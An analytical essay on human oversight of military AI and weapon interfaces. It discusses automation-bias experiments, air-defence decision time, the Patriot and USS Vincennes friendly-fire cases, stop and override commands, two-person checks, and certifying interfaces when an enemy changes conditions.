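Protection against mistakes can also lead to deaths if it delays an urgent shot. And when people have to confirm every action, they soon learn to click without reading. Designers should therefore add a step only where the consequences are serious and the operator may not expect them. STANAG 4671 requires two distinct actions to trigger a system that deliberately ends a drone's flight. It also requires any control that operators must use promptly to be on the first level of a menu or to have its own knob or lever. A Patriot console built on these principles might let an operator ready the launchers with one action in semi-automatic mode but require a second in automatic mode.

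### Stated limits and confidence

Article 14 calls for overseers to understand a system's limits and interpret its output correctly. For target nomination, the screen could show how often the software has been right about this kind of object in similar conditions, and warn when the conditions differ from those in the tests. Similarly, NATO requires a drone's control station to display, on request, the radio link's effective maximum range and how reliably the link works at that range.

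A confidence figure is useful only if it is accurate. If the screen shows 90% for each of 200 nominations, about 180 should turn out to be correct. If only 150 are, the figure misleads the operator, and a warning such as "untested in snow" would be better. The civilian rule assumes fairly stable conditions, but an enemy can make last month's figure worthless by changing its camouflage. The military text would have to give each figure an expiry date and specify what evidence would justify withdrawing it sooner.

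A weapon interface's explanations also need to be tested. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness Properties* borrows definitions from the civilian standard ISO/IEC 22989, including one for explaining how a system reached its output. The paper suggests measuring an explanation by how relevant it is to a fixed set of questions. For a vehicle nominated as a target, these might include "Which features did the software rely on?" and "What else could this be?" Counting how many of the questions an operator can answer correctly would be more informative than checking whether the screen has an "explain" button.

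### Logs of what the operator saw

The logging examples in ISO/IEC 42001 omit the user's response. A weapon log should record the operator's response, along with what was on the screen, for how long, and in which mode.

Civilian drone rules again provide a model. If the certifying authority requires a data recorder, the recorder must continuously log the control station's status and everything sent over the control link. Another recorder captures the crew's voices. The clocks of all the recorders must agree to within half a second.

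Civilian logging assumes that the system's operator keeps physical control of the records. In war, an enemy could capture a console and learn from its log how the force chooses targets. Soldiers may also worry that their superiors will use the log to blame them. These are good reasons to encrypt the records, move them off the console quickly and restrict who can read them, but weaker reasons to keep no log, because a soldier who had only three seconds and a blurred image may need the record to prove it.

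### People with the authority to refuse

Article 26 of the AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Armed forces are good at documenting training, but the authority requirement is harder to carry over. The civilian rule assumes that a clerk can reject the software's advice without asking a manager, and a military hierarchy may not allow this.

The rule could still give reviewers a limited power to block a nomination by refusing it. A commander could overrule the refusal, but would have to look at the evidence and record the decision as their own. Reviewers would also need protection from quotas, since an officer who must approve 50 targets in a morning has little real authority to refuse any of them.

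The reviewer's job is to question the software, which answers the objection that this would encourage junior soldiers to second-guess their commanders. Operations would slow a little, but a force that wants faster approvals can add reviewers. The support requirement should therefore include a maximum workload. NATO already requires a crew large enough for safe operation when one station controls several drones, although its code leaves crew competence to other rules.

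### Tests for automation bias

Governments already accept in principle that automation bias is a problem for weapons. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that urges states to train personnel to reduce the bias. A draft text from the 2025 UN talks on autonomous weapons called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. The draft European standard on oversight goes further by including a clause on testing. A military version should require a measured trial with the actual interface, because research shows that results can vary widely.

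*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which 9,016 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each participant made ten identifications, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the aircraft's features hidden.

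In most rounds, participants then received advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. The advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and the source was described as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology.

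Changing an answer is not necessarily a mistake, since the advice may be right, so these figures measure reliance on the advice more than automation bias. The most useful part of the design for a weapons test is that it records each person's judgement before the machine can influence it.

The participants were also members of the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

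Those percentages appear to count all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. When Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets still did much better, but both rates were about twice the earlier figures. A supplier could therefore make the same console look about twice as safe by including cases where the advice was right.

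The study also found that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust of the advice because, judging by the number of trials, they seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the rates for the matched civilians barely differed. This supports showing accurate test results on the screen. It does not prove that West Point's training caused the difference, because the cadets took part three years after the civilians and differed from them in other ways. The experiment did not test whether people miss a threat when the software does not flag it.

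Results from other experiments differ. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people act as drone operators in a simulation. Participants saw eight aerial images, each marked as showing enemies or civilians and displayed for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it showed enemies or civilians. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

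When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military procedures. Participants were unsure of their memory and could not check it, so deferring to a robot that seemed competent was not unreasonable. The result suggests a risk in interfaces that remove the evidence before the operator decides.

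"Black Box Warfare" tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting aid. According to the study's summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, they tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

Differences between participants may explain some of these results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that experts doing realistic versions of their own work showed much weaker automation bias, or none. Several of the studies with clear bias used online workers who had no stake in the task. But people in an experiment also know that nobody will die and that someone is watching. A force has to test its own reviewers on each new console, at the pace it expects in war, because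 it cannot rely on a general rate of automation bias for soldiers.

### An example: 1,000 nominations

In a hypothetical test, software nominates 1,000 objects as military targets, and 100 of the nominations are wrong. One group of reviewers judges each image before seeing the software's answer and catches 80 of the wrong nominations, while a second group sees the answer first and catches 40.

| | Judge first | See the answer first |
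| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong nominations caught | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 20 | 60 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 90 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| Total approved | 830 | 933 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong | 2.4% | 6.4% |

Judging first prevents 40 mistaken approvals but also loses 63 more genuine targets. That loss matters little if the targets are parked lorries that the force can find again tomorrow, but it may outweigh the benefit if they are missile launchers about to fire on a city.

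Judging first also takes longer. One extra minute per nomination would add almost 17 hours of work, so the force would have to use more reviewers or accept a delay.

If every image on a nomination screen comes from the software's list of proposed targets, reviewers know how the software classified it before they see the label. To get an independent judgement, the designer would have to mix in objects the software did not nominate. This would also show whether reviewers spot targets the software missed, which the experiments with aircraft did not measure.

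A trial can also vary when the software gives its answer. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people flying a simulated drone in virtual reality sorted objects into targets and non-targets. In one condition, a marker that was right 78% of the time turned red or blue as soon as the object appeared. The experiment compares this instant advice with delayed advice, which may conflict with a judgement the person has already begun to form.

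A pass mark for the nomination screen would have to specify at least:

- the highest acceptable share of wrong nominations that reviewers approve, with a stricter limit for errors such as mistaking civilians for fighters;
- the highest acceptable share of correct nominations that they reject;
- the number of nominations per hour and the length of the shift;
- the difficulty of the errors, including images that mislead both the software and the reviewer;
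- who the reviewers are and how much training they have had;
- the number of reviewers and errors in the trial.

The size of a trial affects how precisely it measures reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 errors, their true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 87%, even if each error is an independent test. A requirement to catch "at least 80%" must therefore specify whether the measured rate has to reach 80% or the trial has to show with confidence that the true rate does. The second version needs a better result or a larger trial.

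It also helps to record what reviewers thought before and after seeing the software's answer. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this for operators who defend drones against cyberattacks, and distinguishes those who rightly accept the software's advice from those who rightly keep to their own judgement.

Suppose the reviewers who judge first spot 90 of the 100 wrong nominations, but change their minds about ten of them after seeing the software's answer. They have kept to a correct judgement 89% of the time. Suppose they also reject 150 correct nominations at first and then restore 60 of them, so they have accepted good advice 40% of the time. The final results would be the same as in the table, but the force could now try to find out why reviewers abandoned ten correct rejections, and give them better evidence on the 90 genuine targets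 they still refused.

The civilian idea of testing for automation bias therefore applies to weapon interfaces too, but they would need their own pass marks. A bank could base its pass mark on the cost of a bad loan. A defence ministry would have to decide openly how many mistaken attacks it will accept to avoid missing real threats, which may be why it would rather not set one. Without a pass mark, the ministry still makes that trade-off through the design of the screen and the pace of work.

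### Should civilian and military rules converge?

People who want civilian and military rules to converge point to the shared technology. The European Defence Agency wants defence companies to take civilian rules and standards into account when they plan military AI, and its white paper has a section on "dual compliance" with both. Its contributors include Airbus, Thales and Leonardo, which also sell civilian products and could reuse some of their compliance evidence. Shared terms would also help regulators recognise the same fault in a hospital system and a command post system.

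Azzano and colleagues argue for keeping to aviation engineering's principles of safety and reliability. They want to train specialists to turn answers to the ALTAI questions into precise design recommendations, and warn that the exercise should not become box-ticking.

Their warning resembles the sceptics' main argument, that familiar civilian language will make a weapon seem safer than it is. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the most important dangers come from friction between people and machines, above all from unmitigated automation bias. Guaranteeing a human reviewer would not remove that bias, and it might make commanders less likely to look for it.

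The sceptics are right about rules that transfer only the wording. A ministry could announce that its targeting software follows the principles of Article 14 while its reviewers approve 60 wrong targets in every 1,000. But refusing to borrow would not improve those reviewers' work, and the most valuable civilian provisions would expose the problem. A declared task can be compared with actual use, and a log can show that reviewers spent two seconds on each image. It would make sense for the civilian and military fields to agree first on how to produce such evidence, and for each to set its own limits.

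The name on a certificate can also mislead. An armed drone may meet STANAG 4671 even though the code does not cover its weapons, and few people outside the programme will know about the exclusion. NATO partly addresses this by requiring the certificate to state clearly when a special military requirement makes a drone less safe than the code allows and operating restrictions cannot solve the problem. A ministry that borrowed civilian oversight rules could similarly list, on the front page of a weapon interface's certificate, every function that nobody had tested with operators.

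## What becomes of override, stop and second-person checks when an engagement lasts seconds?

A rule that lets someone override or stop a system assumes that they have time to do it and that stopping makes things safer. Both assumptions can fail in air defence. They are more likely to hold in target nomination, where commanders usually decide how fast people work.

### A time budget

Suppose a radar detects a missile 20 km from the base it is heading for. The defenders have to hit it at least 5 km out. The radar needs five seconds to establish a track, and the interceptor flies at 900 metres per second. These illustrative figures do not describe a real weapon.

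The missile must cover 15 km to reach the 5 km line. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, this takes 50 seconds. The interceptor needs 5.6 seconds to fly 5 km, so the crew must launch it no later than 44.4 seconds after detection. Tracking uses up the first five seconds, which leaves the operator about 39. As a formula:

Operator's time = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − tracking time − interception distance ÷ interceptor speed

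| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile flies from 20 km to 5 km | 50.0 s | 16.7 s |
| Less tracking | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Less interceptor's flight | 5.6 s | 5.6 s |
| Left for the operator | 39.4 s | 6.1 s |

Tripling the missile's speed cuts the operator's time to less than a sixth of what it was, because tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before. Against a missile flying at about 1,400 metres per second, the operator has no time.

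Six seconds is not much more than the four that aircraft manufacturers allowed pilots to recognise and correct a fault, and pilots often needed longer. Operators also have less time per missile when several arrive together. If one operator has to assess three of the slower missiles in turn, each gets 13 seconds.

Better equipment can give the operator more time. Detecting the fast missile at 30 km instead of 20 km adds 11 seconds, while halving the tracking time adds only 2.5 seconds. A clearer screen adds no time, but it may reduce how much the operator needs.

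Waiting for the operator can also deprive the crew of a second shot. Against the slower missile, the operator can take up to 32 seconds and still leave time for another interceptor, provided the crew sees at once that the first has missed. Against the faster missile, there is no time to see the result and fire again, even if the battery launches as soon as it has a track. Requiring human approval is therefore reasonable against the slower missile, but with the faster one the operator would mostly be approving by reflex.

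Horowitz and Scharre (2015) argue in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that a fighter pilot who has only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range, and who relies entirely on sensors and computers, still has meaningful control. In their view, control requires a conscious and informed decision, enough information to know that the attack is lawful, a properly designed and tested weapon, and a trained operator. CNAS, the think tank where both worked, specifies in its *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) that the tests should take place in a realistic operating environment.

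The example is a good argument for judging control by everything that came before the decision, including the pilot's briefing and training, but a weaker one for a veto button. A pilot who has followed the situation for an hour may need only seconds to decide, but an operator whose six seconds begin with an unexpected symbol has much more to work out.

### Why a weapon may have no safe state

The stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act depends on the system having a safe state in which to halt, but a battery that halts in the example above lets the missile through. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas in the 2003 Iraq war, and that none of the nine caused damage or deaths. A crew that had halted its battery to protect friendly aircraft would have given up its defense against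 those missiles.

Whether it is worse to fire wrongly or to hold fire wrongly depends on what the track turns out to be. Suppose that wrongly firing would kill two aircrew, and wrongly holding fire would kill 50 people on the ground. Firing then leads to fewer expected deaths if the chance that the track is hostile exceeds about 4%. If wrongly firing would instead kill 290 people on an airliner, that chance would have to exceed about 85%. The law of war does not reduce to such sums, but they show why an engineer cannot choose one safe default for every track.

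Even restarting a computer can be dangerous, so a crew that expects a missile at any moment has a good reason not to switch off. In 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers, because its computer had been running for so long that it could no longer track missiles precisely. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long without restarting it.

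A stop command can also come too late for a munition already in flight. In the example, the crew has at most 5.6 seconds to call off an interceptor launched at the last moment, minus the time the command takes to reach it. Nobody can call back an unguided shell, and an operator can call off a drone only while the radio link works.

### Halting, aborting and withdrawing authority

One stop button is therefore not enough for a weapon interface. The operator or commander may need to give quite different commands:

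| Command | Effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halt the system | Prevents further launches at any target | Leaves people undefended and may not affect munitions in flight |
| Abort one engagement | Cancels a launch or calls off a munition in flight | Works only up to a certain point on the munition's path |
| Withdraw authority for a class of targets | Forbids attacks on aircraft, for example, while still allowing them on missiles | Fails if the system puts a target in the wrong class |

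American air-defence orders already make some of these distinctions. "Cease fire" lets missiles in flight continue to their targets, while "hold fire" requires the crew to stop them from intercepting if technically possible. An interface should make it just as clear what will happen to missiles already in flight.

The standby order that Patriot commanders improvised in 2003 was a way to halt the whole system. Withdrawing authority to attack aircraft would have been less drastic, but it would not have saved the F-18, because Patriot had classified the plane as a ballistic missile.

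### Patriot in 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both men on board. The crew's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Before firing, they checked the track with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), which sends a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply.

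The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, puts the Patriot crew's decision time at about one minute, longer than the operator has against either missile in the illustration. The inquiry board thought that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

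Brookings considers automation and the speed of automated action probably sufficient on their own to have caused the accident. But the British account suggests the hurry was at least partly man-made. The crew had some time, but neither their training nor their screen gave them a reason to use it. A display showing how long they could safely wait might have helped.

The symbol also made the classification look more certain than it was. The criteria behind it covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed the criteria to the missiles Iraq was known to have.

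The missing IFF reply was just as ambiguous, because the battery's crew had no easy way to tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one with a broken transmitter. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for an unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio.

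*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators also found no negligence, concluding that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. Punishing the operator will not solve the problem if a crew can follow the rules and still shoot down a friendly aircraft.

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles hit the F-18. The Defense Science Board traced the friendly-fire incidents to complex chains of failures, but often lacked the data to identify exact causes. It found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. It also found the displays, software and largely automatic operating procedures poorly suited to the conditions of the war.

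Those conditions were so difficult because coalition sorties far outnumbered missile attacks. If Patriot had mistaken only one in 10,000 of the 41,000 sorties for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks. Even software that rarely mistakes an aircraft for a missile can therefore be wrong in a large share of its alarms.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. That support is important because the standby order that preceded the loss of the F-18 had given officers an extra step but no better information.

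The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every type of IFF failure. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a US Army briefing that called for air-defence controllers to be able to talk directly to aircraft. In the briefing, the Army also acknowledged that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to keep track of everything else in the sky. The Army later changed Patriot's hardware, software and tactics.

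### USS Vincennes in 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* had more time, but they did not use the better information in their computer. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that just over seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain knew of the aircraft for less than four of them. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, judged that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

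The interface had an important weakness. The large screens in front of the captain showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its current altitude, which appeared on small readouts at the consoles.

The other weakness was that the IFF equipment did not follow an aircraft after an operator selected it on the screen. It kept receiving signals from the place where the aircraft had been. One operator selected the airliner at take-off and left the setting unchanged for almost 90 seconds. The equipment picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and the operator announced an F-14 fighter.

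A sailor then reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own readout would have shown it climbing. The air-warfare officer passed the reports on to the captain without checking the readout in front of him. The captain, whose display was set to show the gunboats, ordered the launch. The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people on board.

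Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation. The captain asked about track 4474, but the computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The reply was that the aircraft was descending, which was true of the jet.

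The 1988 investigators ruled out one kind of mix-up between tracks on the ship's data link, but they never satisfactorily explained the false altitude. The later account offers a source for it. This matters because training people to handle stress would not solve a problem with track numbers; the interface would have to warn everyone when a number changes.

The reviewers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one fact would have settled the matter, since the aircraft could have attacked from its true altitude. The investigators wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in his computer system.

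Aegis, the ship's combat system, tracked the climb and recorded an IFF signal that both civilian and military aircraft can send. Crowe noted that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft, which contradicts the claim by Kahn and colleagues in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it had recognised an airliner.

The investigators recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens and making the IFF equipment follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the screens to separate crucial information from the rest. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected changes to the displays and psychological testing for operators. Nobody faced disciplinary action.

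The captain had planned to engage at 20 nautical miles but held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. Waiting would probably have produced a better classification in the Tornado's case, but the captain of the *Vincennes* received a worse report after he waited.

### How the Army and the Navy divide the work

Aegis has automatic and semi-automatic modes much like Patriot's. According to Kahn and colleagues, the two services nevertheless developed opposite habits.

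The Army relied more on automation than the Navy did. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and Army training emphasised rote drills over judgement. On the Navy's Aegis ships, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that IFF equipment might be faulty.

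Kahn and colleagues reasonably conclude that neither approach removes the risk. However, the approaches fail in different ways. A crew that defers to the machine can let a bad classification reach the launcher unchallenged, whereas a correct reading can change on its way to the captain when many people relay it by voice. An interface for an Army crew might therefore need to emphasise doubt, while one for a Navy crew should show the original data to the person who decides.

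The Navy's manual also shows that a preference for human judgement does not guarantee restraint. It told crews to put as many air units as possible on a contact that did not answer IFF. But if time was short, the default was hostile even with a person in charge: "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

### When the link fails

A crew may not notice a partial communications failure. On the night of 21 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles fired by Yemen's Houthi forces. It shot down one, whose crew ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other.

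Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), based on the Navy's investigation, reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening and that the ship's IFF had been failing for weeks. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the sailors on duty did not know IFF was not working. A friendly aircraft without an IFF reply could look to them just like a hostile missile.

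The most direct attempt to intervene was the spoken plea "Stop shooting at us." Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. For almost five minutes after the first report, the officer on the battle watch gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The time available for the missile launch had long since run out, but an order could still have prevented another launch.

A weapon interface should therefore show the condition of its links beside any conclusion that depends on them, because "no reply" and "no reply, IFF faulty" call for different decisions. The Navy has spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident, including the IFF problem, which also affected other ships.

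Friendly fire remained a problem in 2026. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March, and that an American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December. The military was still investigating the F-16's loss, so it is too early to say whether an interface or a link contributed.

Someone also has to decide in advance what a weapon does when its link fails completely. If it always holds fire, an enemy can disarm it by jamming the link, but if it always continues, its commander can no longer call it back. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy took a middle course for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. It required them to be designed so that, if the link failed, they could engage only targets an operator had already selected.

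That is a sensible default for a drone hunting vehicles, because the drone can break off and fly home, but it suits a battery defending a town less well. A commander might let the battery keep engaging ballistic missiles, but not aircraft, for ten minutes, and the screen should show this setting before the link fails. Even this setting carries a risk to aircraft, because Patriot misclassified both the Tornado and the F-18 as missiles. A battery that has lost contact with everyone else therefore needs stricter criteria for classifying a target as a missile.

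### Target nomination, where the hurry is often a choice

Taking another ten minutes to review a building on a target list usually makes the reviewer's side no less safe, unlike a delay in responding to a weapon approaching at 900 metres per second. Override and stop controls for such targets can therefore work much as they do in civilian software, provided commanders give people time to use them.

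The best-known figure for review time is 20 seconds, and it is disputed. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that Israeli intelligence officers had used software called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military rejected this account, calling Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and saying analysts had to verify each target independently. Time-stamped records of what reviewers opened and when they approved each target would help settle the dispute, but outsiders do not have them.

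There is no comparable public figure for the American strikes on Iran in 2026. The Pentagon's total of 13,000 targets in 38 days averages 342 a day. Having two people each spend ten minutes on every target would have taken 114 working hours a day, or about 15 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have required about 42 reviewers. Maven had tens of thousands of users, so the force could easily have staffed a review of that length.

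The ten-minute figure is only an illustration. Some targets take days of work, and planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets well before the war. The totals could therefore reflect either careful or careless review. They do show that a large number of strikes does not by itself force anyone to decide in seconds.

Extending each review from 20 seconds to ten minutes would require 30 times as many reviewers, or reduce the number of targets reviewed to a thirtieth. A commander may have good reasons to refuse. For example, a mobile missile launcher might leave within five minutes and fire on a city that evening. But the launcher's urgency doesn't justify rushing the review of a warehouse that is next in the queue. The interface could keep urgent targets in a separate list and require whoever adds one to state when the opportunity will end and why.

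A minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but a reviewer could easily defeat it by waiting out the timer without reviewing anything. Basing the review pace on trials with planted errors would be better.

### What a second person adds

Article 14(5) of the AI Act requires two people to verify certain biometric matches separately. The *Vincennes* case shows why separate verification matters. Before firing, the captain asked his regional commander to agree to the engagement, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable live data link and could not check anything the ship told him. Three other crew members also supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but Crowe doubted whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

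The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had a separate source. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, his radar showed the aircraft climbing gradually, and he judged it to be an airliner. His second opinion, formed with different equipment, was the most useful one, but nobody had asked him for it. He assumed that the *Vincennes* had a better picture and did not pass on his assessment.

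A second reviewer who looks at the same screen as the first is still useful, but can be much less so than if their mistakes were independent. Suppose one reviewer misses 20 of 100 wrong nominations. If a second reviewer of the same ability makes mistakes independently, the pair will miss only four. But if ten of those 20 nominations have misleading images that would fool anyone looking at that screen, the second reviewer will miss all ten and about one of the other ten, so the pair will miss about 11.

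The check is more useful when the second reviewer sees different evidence, such as data from another sensor or the original video without the software's label, and answers before learning what the first reviewer decided. Rank can also undermine independence. U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser" among the causes of the *Gettysburg* accident. In the Navy, "forceful backup" means firmly challenging a colleague's mistake.

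In air defence, time may rule out a second check of each shot. Two people who need four seconds each cannot take turns within a six-second window. They could decide at the same time, but the force would then need a rule for disagreements, and that rule would in effect determine the outcome in difficult cases. Two-person confirmation is more practical for earlier decisions, such as switching to automatic mode or loading new criteria for what counts as a missile.

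### Deciding before activation

If nobody can judge each shot, a commander can still decide beforehand where a weapon may fire, for how long and at what. An air-defence commander might allow automatic fire for 20 minutes, in one sector, at objects that match the speed and path of a known enemy missile, but exclude the corridor that friendly aircraft use to return to base. Civilian systems can also be too fast for people to correct, and the draft European standard on oversight accounts for them.

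It could also limit the number of launches. Horowitz and Scharre describe the concern that a faulty autonomous weapon might attack many wrong targets. A cap would not prevent the first mistake, but it would force the system to stop and involve a person before repeating it many times.

Deciding early is not always better than deciding late. The Tornado's crew died partly because someone had earlier written criteria broad enough to cover missiles from anywhere in the world. Someone has to adapt such criteria to the actual enemy and test them against friendly and civilian traffic in the area. The advantage of doing this early is that the person has days to do it and can ask others to check the work.

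The main objection is that circumstances change after activation. Suppose a commander lets a drone attack armoured vehicles in an area for an hour, after checking that there is no civilian traffic within 5 km of its edge. A bus travelling at 60 km/h can cover that distance in five minutes, so the check is out of date for the remaining 55. Checks on air traffic expire even faster, because an airliner covers 5 km in about 20 seconds.

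The objection is strong against long permissions over large areas, and against target types that resemble civilian objects. It is much weaker against a ten-minute permission to intercept ballistic missiles, because no airliner flies like one. The system could still mistake something else for a missile, as Patriot did, and a shorter permission only reduces the number of chances to make that mistake.

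Software could also check the limits again just before each attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching machine-readable legal instruments to AI agents, a term it uses broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. The software would evaluate each act against the instrument as it happens, and the responsible person could revoke the agent's authority. This could catch an attack outside the permitted area or after the permitted time. It would not catch an attack on a Tornado jet that the sensors had labelled a missile, because the attack would appear to be within the limits.

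Revoking authority also requires a working link, so a permission that might outlast the link should expire automatically unless someone renews it. A drone looking for vehicles can return to base when its permission expires. It would be safer for a battery defending a town to fall back to a narrower permission, since the next missile may arrive a minute after the original permission expires.

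## Could a weapon interface be certified when the enemy changes the conditions?

An aviation authority can certify a flight deck because it knows roughly how airlines will use the deck and can arrange tests in similar conditions. It also hears about accidents and can ground an unsafe aeroplane. Armed forces can do only some of this for a weapon interface, and an enemy will try to make the tests out of date.

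### A domain that the enemy can change

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have designed it to work and shown that it does. For an airliner, these include weather, air traffic and airports. The European Defence Agency argues that this domain is largely fixed in civil aviation, because regulations define flight paths and procedures, and changes come slowly, with plenty of notice. A military domain can shift at any time because an opponent conceals and deceives.

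The agency's example is software on a fighter aircraft that detects anti-aircraft missile batteries. During the night, the enemy covers its batteries with vegetation. The software has learned to treat vegetation as background, so the next day it misses batteries it would have found the day before. The software and the display have not changed, and a pilot who sees no batteries on the screen has no sign that the software has become less reliable.

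The flight-deck rule on managing errors, section 25.1302(d), excludes errors caused by violence or threats. In normal use, however, a weapon's operators face an enemy who tries to provoke mistakes. The enemy might imitate the flight path of a friendly aircraft or fill the operator's screen with decoys, and a console that crews have tested with 20 tracks may be unusable with 200. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires tests against adversaries who adapt, but testers can imitate only the tactics they think of.

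The agency's white paper is inconsistent about how much deception matters. Another chapter calls painting tanks pink to fool AI "a very remote concern", because autonomous vehicles still struggle to cross open country without satellite navigation. That may be a sensible way to set research priorities, but it doesn't help an authority that has to approve a finished weapon.

Some interface properties depend much less on the enemy. New camouflage does not affect whether a soldier can read an alert in bright sunlight or tell automatic mode from semi-automatic. An authority could approve these properties for years at a time, and give a much shorter approval to any claim about how well people and software recognise targets together.

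### What 300 successful trials prove

Suppose operators use a targeting screen to identify vehicles in 300 trials and get every one right. If their true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. As a formula for *n* trials without a failure:

Highest failure rate consistent with the test = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

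To lower the limit to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. With one failure in 300 trials, the limit would be about 1.6%.

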